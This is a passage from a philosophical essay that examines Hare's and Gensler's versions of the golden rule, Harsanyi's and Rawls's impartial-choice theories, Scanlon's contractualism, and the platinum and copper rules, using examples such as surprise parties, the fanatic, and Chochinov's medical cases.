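Hare's argument depends on the claim that a person who fully knows another's preference must acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen if they were in the other's place with the other's preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this claim the Principle of Conditional Reflection. He formulated it as the principle that if I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical case, I must have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Hare approved of Gibbard's reconstruction, remarking that he, "unlike many writers, gets me right".

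This principle would close the loophole in Gensler's rule. The man who loves parties could no longer say that he is happy for people to throw him a party if he were someone who dreaded them. Under the principle, if he fully knows how much he would dread the party, he must now dislike the idea of being thrown one in that situation.

Hare thinks this is true because of what the word "I" means. When I call someone in an imagined case "I", I am partly describing the case and partly taking that person's side. His best examples involve suffering. Suppose someone is maltreating a man who hates it, and I imagine being put immediately in the man's place, with his feelings. It would be very odd to say that I know exactly how bad this would be for me but don't object to it.

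Other preferences are harder to share. A sadist wants to cause pain. I can know that I would want this too if I were a sadist, but knowing it doesn't make me want anyone to help me in that case. I would rather they stopped me. Rabinowicz uses this example to argue that the principle needs at least some qualification. He suggests treating it as a requirement of rationality for people who are confident in their own preferences, rather than as a truth about the meaning of a word.

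Hare could reply that counting the sadist's preference doesn't mean he should get his way, since his victims' preferences will usually outweigh it. That is true, but it makes the outcome depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose the guest longs to keep the silver, with a strength of 5, and her host is so rich that he barely cares, with a strength of 2. By Hare's method, the host ought to let her take it. It might be kind of him to give her the silver, but it seems wrong to say that she gets a claim to it by wanting it badly enough.

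Gensler and Hare each have trouble with the case the other handles. Gensler lets the evaluator decide what to accept in the imagined case, which deals with the greedy guest but permits the unwanted party. Hare makes the evaluator take on the recipient's preference, which rules out the party but lets the greedy guest's preference count in deciding who owns the silver.

Hare's version also has to specify which preferences count. Suppose the neighbour is a strict vegetarian who hates the thought of anyone eating steak, even in private. If the man next door imagines having *all* her preferences, he must weigh this one against his own wish to eat steak. He could count only preferences about a person's own experiences, but that would exclude wishes about what happens after their death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pharaoh Cheops, who wanted a big funeral. Hare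 described the question of which preferences to include as unfinished business, which is awkward for an argument that is supposed to rest on the logic of moral words.

*Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal, 2019) keeps a restricted version of the argument. Daskal is ambivalent about conditional reflection for preferences in general, and relies instead on what people would be inclined to *prescribe*. The evaluator has to reflect those inclinations only when he thinks they are informed about what matters. This seems to exclude the sadist. It also means that if a woman's upbringing has taught her that her own wishes hardly count, someone who imagines being in her place may have to give her interests more weight than she does.

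Daskal accepts that his version doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself, but argues that it still puts important constraints on moral judgements. It is more believable than Hare's, but it lets the evaluator's own values affect the result again, since he decides who is informed. The man who loves parties could claim that his neighbour dreads them because he is mistaken about what makes life worthwhile. He would at least need to believe this, whereas under Gensler's rule he only had to be willing to be treated the same way in his neighbour's place.

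### How much of the evaluator is left

A host can easily imagine disliking broccoli, because he would still be much the same man. Ishmael would find it harder to imagine being Queequeg, because he would have to give up his religion, his upbringing, his memories and his view of himself. The philosophers C. C. W. Taylor and J. L. Mackie both worried that after so great a change, little of the original person would remain to do the judging. If everything about the imagined person belongs to Queequeg, it is hard to see in what sense he is Ishmael.

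Flores makes a similar objection using the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which a man called Craig crawls through a small door and experiences whatever the actor John Malkovich experiences. If Craig has exactly Malkovich's experiences, including his reactions to them, nothing is left to make him Craig. But if he still knows that he is Craig, his experiences aren't the same as Malkovich's. Flores concludes that nobody can accurately imagine being in another person's place, and that any golden rule requiring this is impossible to follow.

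This seems too strong. A person can have an accurate idea of something without becoming it, just as someone who has studied a map can know his way around a town he has never visited. The man who loves parties can know that his neighbour would spend the evening wishing everyone would leave, without wishing it himself. Flores is right that imagining her experience vividly doesn't make the picture accurate, and the experiments on taking another person's perspective support him on that point. But this is a reason for the man to get better information about her, which he can do without being her.

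Taylor and Mackie's worry is more serious for Hare than for Gensler. On Gensler's version, the evaluator judges the imagined case with his own actual character, so nothing of him has to remain in the case itself. But Hare says that the evaluator must care about the person in the imagined case because that person is himself. If they are not the same person, Hare's argument gives the evaluator no reason to share that person's preferences.

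Hare replies that the word "I" doesn't stand for any particular set of characteristics. I could have been born somewhere else, with different parents and different tastes, and I could have lacked any characteristic I have. So I might have been Napoleon. A world in which I was Napoleon would have the same kinds of people and events as this one, and would differ only in which person was me. Hare allows that I can also consider being a stove or a mountain, although there would be no point, since I can't care what happens to me if I become one.

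Zeno Vendler, another philosopher, thought that no second world was needed. When I imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo, I imagine the actual battle from where he stood, not a different battle in which I have replaced him. On this view, the driver who imagines being the cyclist is still thinking about the same street and the same bicycle. This would solve the No-Conflict Problem, because all his preferences would be about one situation.

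Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view attractive but argues that it weakens another part of Hare's argument. Conditional reflection is plausible as an expression of concern for oneself. I care now about what would happen to me if I lost my job or fell ill, because it would be happening to *me*. If imagining being the cyclist only means imagining the street from her perspective, then the person I am imagining is her, and my concern for myself doesn't extend to her. I may sympathise with her, but Hare was trying to show that anyone who makes moral judgements has to take her preferences into account, including people who aren't sympathetic.

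So Hare has a problem whether or not the imagined person is me. If she is me, my preference about the imaginary case doesn't conflict with my preference about the actual one unless something else connects them. If she is somebody else, I don't have to share her preference.

### The fanatic

The creditor in *Freedom and Reason* gives up his plan because he doesn't want to go to prison. But a creditor who believed strongly enough that debtors deserve a hard time might want to go to prison himself if he were a debtor. Hare called such a person a fanatic, and in that book he conceded that the argument doesn't work against fanatics. Rorty's Nazi, who would favour his own elimination if he turned out to be Jewish, is a fanatic in this sense.

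The people this Nazi wants to kill don't think they deserve to die, so to reverse roles fully he has to imagine wanting to live as much as they do and regarding his ideal as a monstrous delusion. He may instead be imagining himself with a Jewish grandmother and all his present convictions, going nobly to his death for the sake of the race. Many people who say they would accept the same treatment have probably never imagined having the other person's preferences.

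But he might imagine it accurately and in detail and still say that he wants someone to kill him in that case. Gensler's rule depends on his present attitude, which he has now stated, so the rule provides no further objection to the killing, though this doesn't make the killing right.

Hare later tried to deal with the fanatic as well. If the Nazi really knows how much the other man wants to live, conditional reflection gives him an equally strong wish to be kept alive if he were in that man's place. His racial ideal is just one more preference, which he has to weigh against this wish. If the ideal has a strength of 7 and the wish to live has a strength of 10, he can't judge that he ought to kill the man. If he still insisted that he ought to, he would be giving his ideal extra weight because it is his, which Hare regards as a kind of egoism.

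*Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* (Munzer, 1984) reports that Hare came to think that there couldn't be a pure fanatic, even in theory, if that means someone who is able and willing to think the matter through and still holds opinions that conflict with utilitarianism. This seems to follow from Hare's method rather than from a prediction about people. A fanatic whose ideal is weaker than the preferences against it will give it up if he thinks as Hare requires. If his ideal is stronger than all of them, utilitarianism supports it, so his opinion doesn't conflict with utilitarianism.

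If the Nazi's ideal had a strength of 12, then by Hare's method he should go ahead with the killing, which is an uncomfortable result. Hare thought preferences this strong were very improbable, and he is probably right, because hardly anyone wants anything as much as an innocent man wants not to be killed. This is less reassuring when there are a great many Nazis and few victims. Even in the case of one Nazi and one victim, the case against killing the victim shouldn't get weaker the more his killer wants to do it.

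The Nazi can also reject conditional reflection. He may say, "I know exactly how much he wants to live, and I don't care, even when I imagine being him." According to Hare, he must have failed to imagine it fully or misunderstood the word "I". It seems more natural to say that he fully understands and is cruel. Munzer argues that Hare's utilitarianism rests on a substantive moral intuition, though Hare tried to do without one. If so, it could well be the intuition that other people's preferences deserve the same concern as one's own, which the Nazi lacks.

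Hare also deliberately leaves a way out of his argument. A man who just does what he wants, and never says that anyone ought to do anything, makes no moral judgements to universalize, and Hare admits that the argument doesn't apply to him.

### Positions with different histories

In June 1963, as black students were enrolling at the University of Alabama, President Kennedy asked white Americans to imagine being black. According to *Understanding the Golden Rule*, he asked whether they would be content if they couldn't vote, go to the best public schools, eat at most restaurants or sit at the front of the bus, and he was sure they wouldn't be.

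The political philosopher Iris Marion Young is sceptical of this kind of exchange. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), she argues that people can't reverse positions in imagination, because a position includes not only circumstances but also a history and relations to other people, who have histories of their own. A white man who imagines a waiter refusing to serve him can imagine the insult, but not so easily having expected it since he was five, or having parents who taught him how to behave when it happened. He would also have to imagine how people like him look to someone who has lived with such treatment, which he is in the worst position to know.

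Young also thinks that trying to swap places can do harm. One of her examples is a survey that Oregon used in deciding which medical treatments to pay for. Many able-bodied people imagined needing a wheelchair and said they would rather be dead. People who use wheelchairs generally don't think this about their lives. The able-bodied respondents had imagined losing the use of their legs while keeping their current fears and habits, and hadn't imagined having used a wheelchair for twenty years.

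A defender of full role reversal can say that these people did it badly, because they kept their own preferences instead of taking on those of wheelchair users. That is a fair reply if the question is what fairness is, since people can fail to apply a correct definition. It is less helpful as advice, because these people thought they were doing what the defender recommends and couldn't have noticed the mistake by imagining harder.

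Young thinks people in different positions can still understand each other if they start by assuming that there is a lot they don't know, then ask questions and listen to the answers. She calls this reciprocity asymmetrical because each person takes the other's point of view seriously without pretending that the two are interchangeable.

Kennedy's appeal still has some use. His white listeners didn't need to know everything about being black in Alabama to see that they wouldn't be content with it. They could tell just by imagining it that they would hate being turned away from restaurants. It would have been much harder to imagine what they would want done about it, but in 1963 they could have asked plenty of black Americans.

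## When several people with different preferences are affected

A burglar on trial can use the golden rule as Kant's criminal did and ask the judge whether she would want to spend three years in prison. Full role reversal, in which the judge also imagines having his preferences, only strengthens his argument, because he wants to go home.

But the sentence also affects people outside the courtroom. Suppose the burglar has been breaking into homes along a street of twenty households. If the judge imagines being one of the householders, she will want him in prison. So she reaches opposite conclusions depending on whether she imagines being the burglar or a householder, and the golden rule gives her no way to choose between them.

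In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare replies that Kant's criminal treats a case with many parties as if it had only two. The judge has to put herself in the place of everyone the sentence affects. This seems right, but she then needs a way to combine what she finds. Suppose prison is worse than freedom for the burglar by 8, and better for each of twenty households by 1. If she compares him with the households one at a time, he wins every comparison by 8 to 1, but if she adds the households together, he loses by 20 to 8. The driver with two cyclists to consider had the same problem.

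Adding up the preferences gives the right answer here, but only because the householders' combined preferences outweigh the burglar's, which is slightly worrying. If the street had only seven households, the burglar's preference would outweigh theirs by 8 to 7 and he would go free. And if the householders would sleep just as well after an innocent man was convicted, the sum would favour convicting him too. A utilitarian can point out that burglars move on to other streets, and that people would stop trusting the courts if the truth came out. Both points are true, but most people would say that the reason not to imprison the innocent man is that he didn't commit the burglary.

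### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi tried to show that anyone who judges impartially has to add up the utilities of everyone affected. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid minor official. This preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. Harsanyi thinks it would become one if the man chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of occupying any position in either. The man would still know he was rich, but would have to do his best to ignore it.

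According to the standard theory of rational choice, someone facing a gamble should multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, which is its expected utility. With *n* people, the chance of being each of them is 1/*n*, so the expected utility is

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

This is the average utility of everyone in the society, so the impartial chooser is a utilitarian. The judge, for example, would imagine having a 20/21 chance of being a household that gains 1 and a 1/21 chance of being the burglar, who loses 8. Her expected gain from sending him to prison is 12/21, or about 0.57.

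Much depends on whether the chooser imagines having other people's preferences as well as their circumstances. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) compares Harsanyi's method with one that the economist William Vickrey proposed in 1945. Vickrey's chooser doesn't know what income he will have, but he keeps his own preferences. This resembles the acceptance test with a lottery added, and someone who enjoys taking risks could use it to recommend a very unequal society to people who hate taking them. In Harsanyi's version from 1955 onwards, the chooser has an equal chance of having each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" as well as their circumstances.

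As Mongin points out, someone who doesn't know who he will be doesn't logically have to think every possibility is equally likely. He might refuse to assign any probabilities. Harsanyi's assumption of equal probabilities is easier to defend as a way of giving everyone the same weight than as an estimate of likelihood. But anyone who defends it this way has assumed that people deserve equal weight, and can't also claim to have derived that from the chooser's ignorance.

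### Two people and two scales

Suppose a village has to choose a policy for its hall. Policy A lets bands play until midnight on Saturdays, and policy B closes the hall at nine. X loves dancing, and Y lives next door.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| X's utility | 10 | 0 |
| Y's utility | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |
| Average if Y's numbers are doubled | 5 | 6 |

Someone with an equal chance of being X or Y should choose A, by 5 to 3. If we double Y's numbers, B wins by 6 to 5. B wins whenever we multiply Y's numbers by more than about 1.67.

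This is a problem because doubling the numbers needn't mean that Y cares twice as much. Harsanyi uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which economists work out from people's choices between gambles. In his example, a man pays $5 for one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. Since he accepts such poor odds, he must value the win at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing the $5.

Now suppose Y would be equally happy with a coin toss between the two policies or a definite compromise that closes the hall at half past ten. The compromise must then be halfway between the policies on her scale. It gets a 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, and a 6 on a scale from 0 to 12. Y would make the same choices either way, just as a room's temperature is the same whether we measure it in Fahrenheit or Celsius. So we can't work out from her choices which of her scales to compare with X's.

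Harsanyi has another argument for utilitarianism which doesn't use an imaginary lottery, but it also leaves open how to compare different people's utilities. He assumes that each person's preferences are rational, that the moral judge's are too, and that the judge prefers one option to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. It follows that the judge must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He adds that the judge should treat everyone equally, which makes the weights equal. But giving Y equal weight on her 12-point scale is the same as giving her double weight on her 6-point scale, so equal weights don't settle what the village should do until somebody has matched people's scales.

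In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish comparisons of *levels* (whether one person is better off than another) from comparisons of *units* (whether one person's gain is bigger than another's). Both can be obvious. As Greaves and Lederman say elsewhere, Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the difference between them was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. Only comparisons of units matter for Harsanyi's sum. If Y is a much happier person than X, we could add 100 to Y's numbers for both A and B, and A's total would still exceed B's by the same amount.

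### How to compare strengths of preference

Harsanyi thinks we can compare different people's needs because we do it all the time. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody has to decide who needs it most. That person may judge badly, but it would be silly to let everyone go hungry over philosophical doubts.

His method is to imagine being in each person's place, with that person's tastes, and ask how much satisfaction each option would bring. It relies on what he calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same after allowing for differences in taste, education and background. For example, a man who can't stand seafood can allow for a fish lover's tastes and then assume that she enjoys a good dinner about as much as he does.

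We can't test this postulate directly, because we can't observe other people's feelings. Harsanyi replies that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He thinks it is illogical to accept the postulate in that case and reject it when we compare how much people enjoy their dinners.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't help the village much. We can be sure that Y has feelings without knowing whether a noisy Saturday is as bad for her as a cancelled dance is for X. To apply the postulate, we first have to allow for differences in their tastes, including how much each of them cares, which is what the village is trying to find out.

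A rough comparison may be enough. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a mathematical model in which we can rank some people's situations against each other, but not all. If the villagers know Y well enough to say that her numbers should be multiplied by something between 1 and 1.5, they can choose A. If they can only say it is between 1 and 2, they need to know more before they can choose by this method.

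Rawls objects that utilities of this kind only express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that a person's willingness to take risks for something is evidence of how important it is to them. If a man risked his life to escape a despotic government that wouldn't let him go to university, he must want an education very badly, and society has good reason to help him get one.

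That is convincing for the student, but less so for Ann and Ben. Ann would rather toss a coin for $1,000 than take a sure $400, and Ben would rather take the $400. If we score nothing as 0 and $1,000 as 10 for both of them, the coin toss scores 5, so $400 scores less than 5 for Ann and more than 5 for Ben. Harsanyi's method would therefore favour giving a spare $400 to Ben. Perhaps he would get more out of it, but he may just be more nervous than Ann, and it is hard to see why that should entitle him to the $400.

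### Whether everyone would rank the same lives alike

To use Harsanyi's method, the chooser needs extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, such as being X at a dance and being Y in a quiet house. Greaves and Lederman use the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Someone with extended preferences can rank being Makena and eating meat, with her tastes, against being Laurence and eating fish, with his. If that person can also rank gambles between such lives, we can work out how much better one life is than another. So if everybody had the same extended preferences, Harsanyi would have his common scale.

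The philosophers David Gauthier and Alfred MacKay, among others, have doubted whether such choices can do what Harsanyi needs. The difficulty is whose values the chooser should use. If she keeps her own, her ranking depends on who she is, but if she gives up all her values to be neutral, she seems to have no basis for ranking the lives.

Harsanyi thinks the ranking of lives doesn't depend on who makes it. Preferences have causes, such as upbringing, education and temperament, and the laws of psychology are the same for everyone. If two people had had all the same influences, they would want the same things. So he proposes including all those influences in the description of each life, which would leave nothing to make people disagree about which life is better.

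Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. Suppose your preferences between comfort and excitement depend on your age. At age *t*, the utility of a life with comfort *c* and excitement *e* is

(*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

As you get older, you give more weight to comfort, but the formula doesn't measure whether you like getting older. It ranks combinations of comfort and excitement at a given age, not the ages themselves. Take a life in which log *c* is 3 and log *e* is 2. Its utility is 2.25 at age 25 and 2.5 at age 50. Dividing the whole formula by *t*/100 reverses that order, giving 9 at age 25 and 5 at age 50, without changing any of your preferences between comfort and excitement at either age.

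With a complete psychology, we could know which preferences each upbringing produces, but we would have many different rankings and no single ranking that everyone shares. The chooser's own upbringing also keeps influencing her while she thinks about other people's.

Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and pay, than a financial adviser with an adviser's, because he thinks an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't care about this if he were a financial adviser, but he does now. He expects an adviser who values an opulent life to have the opposite preference. These two extended preferences about the same pair of lives conflict.

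Harsanyi's defenders also argue that if I took on every feature of Y's personality, nothing of mine would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Y. Its value must then be the same whoever imagines living it, so everyone who is rational and well informed should rank the lives in the same way. Broome accepts the premises but not the conclusion, which follows only if there is always a fact about which of two lives is better. He doubts that there is one for the academic and the adviser. Knowledge and luxury are different goods, and people can weigh them differently without being irrational or misinformed.

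Broome's objection seems right, and it matters for any test of fairness that relies on extended preferences. Mongin shows that if observers' extended preferences differ, each observer may end up with their own utilitarian formula. In the village, an observer who thinks dancing is the point of life might match the scales so that A wins, while one who values peace and quiet might match them so that B wins. Both have imagined being X and being Y, with each person's tastes, and have given themselves an equal chance of being either. The verdict still depends on the evaluator's own preferences, as it did when the host served broccoli.

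Greaves and Lederman defend extended preferences against the charge that they make no sense. People say that they would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus, and it doesn't matter that nobody can offer them the choice, since a sick man can prefer to be well when there is no cure. But they agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, and they argue that a theory of well-being based on them has to accept one of three bad results. The first is that it may go against what people want for their own lives. If most people would rather be Makena eating fish than Makena eating meat, a theory that combines everyone's rankings could say that fish is better for her even if she prefers meat. The theory could avoid this by leaving a great many lives impossible to compare, which is the second bad result. The third is that the connection between what people prefer and what is good for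 them would depend on the whole pattern of preferences, in a way that Greaves and Lederman find deeply unattractive.

Combining the rankings is difficult in itself. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, finds a related problem. It recommends giving up Arrow's condition that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. That may be the best solution, but the village's choice between A and B could then depend on how people rank some third policy.

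None of this shows that we can't compare people's well-being. Broome is sure that we can, and concludes in *Extended preferences* (1998) that the comparisons need some basis other than preferences. If he is right, the judge can still say that a three-year sentence is worse for the burglar than losing one television is for a householder. But she is then relying on a view about what is good for people, not only on what she would prefer in their places.

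### Rawls's veil of ignorance

The political philosopher John Rawls would regret it if people shared one ranking of all possible lives. In his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume, he argues that anyone who lived by such a ranking would be a "bare person", ready to abandon any loyalty or conviction for a higher place on the scale. He imagines a society of two groups, one that loves the quiet contemplation of nature and one that loves risk and competition, each with a distaste for the other's way of life. He sees no common basis on which the two groups could compare their lives, and thinks a theory of justice should manage without one.

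Rawls also imagines people choosing in ignorance. His choosers represent citizens from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides what those citizens want from life, and they don't imagine having each person's tastes in turn. So they choose principles that will secure what he calls primary goods, which people need whatever their aims: basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Citizens get equal liberties and fair opportunities, and inequalities in the other goods must benefit the people who have least.

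This last requirement can give very different results from an average. Suppose the poorest people in one society earn $20,000 and the average income is $60,000, while in another the poorest earn $21,000 and the average is $30,000. If liberties and opportunities are the same in both, Rawls's principle favours the second society, while Harsanyi's method would almost certainly favour the first. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objects that choosing by the worst possible outcome leads to absurd decisions. Moehler (2018) thinks the dispute is really about morality, because Rawls deliberately leaves out probabilities to protect individuals from having their losses outweighed by other people's gains.

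Rawls's approach has a clear advantage in dealing with greed. Strong feelings don't give anyone a claim to society's resources, so the dinner guest's longing for the silver gives him no right to it. The villagers can also see what income and freedoms each person has without measuring how much X loves dancing or how satisfied anyone is.

People with unusual tastes may do badly. Rawls compares a man who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If they have equal incomes, the first will be content and the second miserable, and Rawls thinks this is fair. He says that adults have some control over their tastes, and that it would be unfair for people with modest tastes to have less because others lacked foresight or self-discipline.

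That seems fair to say to the wine lover, but not to someone who never chose an inconvenient taste and can't get rid of it. The flatmate who finds the bathroom revolting is no more extravagant than the one who doesn't mind it. If the two had equal incomes, equal freedom and equal hours of housework, the rota would be fair by any standard that counted only these things. Rawls also sets aside special medical needs, which he admits may require a different measure.

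Rawls doesn't intend primary goods as a standard for flatmates, though. They are for judging a society's main institutions, and he says that other relationships call for other considerations. His example is birthdays, when we choose presents by knowing well what the other person wants. So he would presumably agree that the man who loves parties should find out what his neighbour likes, but Rawls's principles of justice don't require this.

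### Scanlon's reasonable rejection

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon applies a different test to individual acts. An act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that the grounds for rejecting a principle must be *generic reasons*, which people have because of their position and not because of who they are. To judge a principle about surprise parties, we needn't know that this particular neighbour dreads them. Anyone planning one can see that some people would, and that coming home to thirty guests would be an ordeal for them. Asking one of her friends beforehand takes very little effort. So the neighbour could reasonably reject a principle that let the planner go ahead without finding out.

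Scanlon compares people's complaints one by one instead of adding them together. In his best-known example, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. If we added up the viewers' disappointment, it would outweigh Jones's pain once the audience was large enough. But Jones's complaint is stronger than any single viewer's, so on Scanlon's view we should free him however many people are watching.

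The burglar also won every separate comparison, but Scanlon considers more than how much each person stands to lose. He also gives weight to whether people had a fair chance to avoid a burden. The burglar could have stayed out of prison by not breaking into houses, while the householders could do little to avoid him. This makes it harder for him to reasonably reject a principle that allows his punishment. Considering that chance also protects the innocent man, who did nothing to bring the punishment on himself, even if everyone on the street would feel safer with him in prison.

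Scanlon still has to compare people, since somebody has to judge that electric shocks are worse than missing fifteen minutes of football. But he doesn't compare them by how strongly each person feels. His earlier paper "Preference and Urgency" (1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but he has a weaker claim to our help with building it than with getting enough to eat. Most people would probably agree, even though this means offering him the thing he wants less.

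Unusual dislikes are harder. Suppose a woman finds an out-of-tune piano agonising, and the man next door practises on one every evening. If her position is "living next to someone who plays the piano", her complaint is mild, and she can't reasonably reject a principle that lets him play until nine. If it is "living next to a sound that one finds agonising", her complaint is much stronger. Scanlon allows a position to include general facts about people's aims and capacities, so either description might be acceptable. The broad description leaves out how bad the noise is for her, but a narrow enough one would fit almost nobody else, and the man would again have to work out how her agony compares with his wish to practise.

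## Letting each person judge by their own preferences

If the acceptance test fails because it relies on the preferences of the person acting, the obvious repair is to ask the person affected. The man with the piano could ask his neighbour when she would like him to stop, instead of trying to work it out himself.

### Platinum and copper

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the golden rule was a good standard that people could improve on by treating others, "wherever possible", as those others want. He suggested this in "Facts, Standards, and Truth" (1961), an addendum to later editions of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, and New World Encyclopedia's *Golden Rule* repeats the suggestion. Most of the difficulties arise in cases where treating people as they want isn't possible.

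Treating others as they want to be treated is now usually called the platinum rule. KevinMD's *The Platinum Rule in health care* (2026) presents the name as recent, but Tony Alessandra and Michael O'Connor used it as the title of a business book in 1996. The Common Reader's *Time to Revise the Golden Rule* gives an example from the writer's marriage. She once bought her husband, a straightforward historian, a flowing white linen poet's shirt that she ended up wearing herself. She now buys him comic books and long history books that she will never want to borrow.

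Understanding Humanism derives something close to the platinum rule from the golden rule. I shouldn't buy my friend salt and vinegar crisps just because I like them. I should buy her favourite flavour, because I would like people to buy me mine. This is the general-standard reading again, and it gives the right answer only because I care which flavour I get. A boy who is happy with any flavour would have no reason, on this reading, to ask his friend what she likes, whereas the platinum rule requires him to ask regardless of his own tastes.

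Huang Yong calls his version the Copper Rule, which he develops from the *Zhuangzi*, the source of the seabird story, and from the Confucian philosopher Mencius. Under this rule, we should do to others what they would have us do to them, and not do what they would not have us do. Huang thinks this avoids two faulty assumptions in the golden rule: that people's needs and preferences are uniform, and that whatever everyone desires is good. It clearly avoids the first but may not avoid the second, because it still treats desires as the measure of what to do. If Goodman's drunkard has a companion who is just as keen to get drunk, the Copper Rule seems to require the drunkard to pour him another glass.

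*从调节性原则到礼仪构成性规则*, a critique in Chinese, finds Huang's argument unsuccessful for a different reason. It objects that he looks for a principle, as modern philosophers do, and overlooks an insight of classical Confucian ethics. The title contrasts principles that regulate conduct with the rules that make up a ritual. Rituals can help when preferences are hard to discover. A funeral guest who doesn't know what the widow wants can still treat her decently by following mourning customs, and she would probably rather not be asked.

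### Bert and Ellen

The platinum rule has had most influence in medicine, where a wrong guess about what someone wants can be fatal. Chochinov (2022), in *The Platinum Rule*, argues that doctors can use themselves as a guide only while their patients' values and experiences resemble their own. A doctor who imagines being very old, disabled or disfigured may decide that he wouldn't want to live like that, and then pity a patient who feels no self-pity. Chochinov calls this "distorted compassion" and thinks it can lead doctors to withhold tests and treatment from people who very much want them.

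His main example is Bert, a 74-year-old man whose mouth cancer had returned. Surgery had left him hoarse, disfigured and dependent on a feeding tube, and his pain was getting worse. One of his oncologists told him his last days would be much worse and suggested he consider medical assistance in dying. Bert and his wife were religious and wouldn't consider it. A palliative care consultant then controlled the pain with gabapentin and small doses of methadone, and another oncologist tried immunotherapy, which worked surprisingly well. Six months later Bert was weeding his garden and described his quality of life as excellent.

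The happy ending makes the story more persuasive than it should be. If the immunotherapy had failed and Bert had died within a week, the oncologist would have been just as wrong about what Bert wanted. Chochinov is also guessing when he attributes the oncologist's suggestion to the golden rule, as he more or less admits. The oncologist may have thought that a man in Bert's condition should know all his options.

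Scientific American's *Better Patient Care Calls for a ‘Platinum Rule’* describes a case that is harder to excuse. Chochinov's sister Ellen, who had severe cerebral palsy, was struggling to breathe. While deciding whether to insert a breathing tube, the intensive care doctor asked Chochinov whether she read magazines. Chochinov took the question as a way of finding out whether her life was worth saving. Ellen read widely, but she would presumably have wanted to breathe even if she hadn't.

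### Doing what people want and doing what they consent to

Bert's oncologist guessed wrong about what Bert wanted, but he did nothing to Bert without permission. He made a suggestion and Bert turned it down. We can let the recipient decide in two ways. Under the platinum rule, we do what the recipient wants. Under a *consent test*, an act is fair only if the recipient consents to it.

People can consent to things they don't want, and want things they haven't consented to. A patient consents to a root canal that she doesn't want. The man who loves parties would want a surprise party, but his neighbour can't ask for his consent without spoiling the surprise. A strict consent test therefore forbids every surprise party, including the ones people love. The platinum rule allows the neighbour to throw the party if she is right that he would want it.

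They differ even more over requests. Taken literally, the platinum rule would have a host give the silver to a dinner guest who wants to keep it. Chochinov doesn't take the rule literally. He writes that doctors can't and shouldn't satisfy every preference, such as those of a patient whose self-loathing makes him refuse everything, or of one who demands everything because he expects more than medicine can do. He told Scientific American that medicine can't be "a take-out service" because its resources are limited. He still wants doctors to find out why a patient is making a request before they turn it down.

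This is sensible advice, but it means something other than the patient's wishes decides which wishes count. Suppose two patients want the last bed in intensive care. Their doctor can get to know them as people and sympathise with both, but she can still give the bed to only one of them.

If refusing the guest the silver counts as doing something to him, the consent test lets him veto the refusal and becomes as demanding as the platinum rule. The test seems never to require anyone to hand anything over, but the guest can say, "You are depriving me of the silver, and I don't consent to that." The same kind of redescription turned Gensler's "pull the drowning man out" into "do not leave him in the water".

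To stop this, the test has to apply only to acts that need the recipient's permission. A barber needs a customer's consent to cut off her ponytail because the customer has a right to decide about her own hair. A woman doesn't need her boyfriend's consent to leave him, however strongly he objects, because he has no right to decide whether she stays. The host can likewise keep the silver without permission because it is his. So anyone who applies the consent test must already know who has a right to what, which is a large part of what a definition of fairness should explain.

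In exchange, the consent test gives the right answer about the $100 debt, which the debtor must repay unless the lender lets him off.

### Saying no

Defenders of the golden rule have their own answer to excessive demands. Tapper reports that Gensler uses the name "Doormat Fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the golden rule requires us always to do what others want. We may refuse a request if we are willing for others to refuse us in similar circumstances. So the host can keep his silver, as he could under Gensler's version of role reversal.

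This gives the platinum rule a limit it needs, but the limit again depends on the evaluator's own preferences. Kant's rich, healthy man may refuse everybody because he is willing to be refused by everybody. A man who is crushed whenever a friend refuses him a loan can't refuse one himself, and his friends will soon learn to ask him for loans. Gensler seems to see the problem, since he adds that the rule works best for people who love themselves and care how others treat them.

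Tapper thinks Gensler's reply misses his objection about Simpson, whose requests to Flanders may be perfectly reasonable even though he never returns the help. But the reply seems to help here too. Flanders can ask whether he would accept a refusal if *he* had spent years ignoring his neighbour's troubles. He probably would, so he may stop helping. Under the platinum rule he would have to continue, because Simpson still wants his lawn mown.

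### Wishes that involve other people

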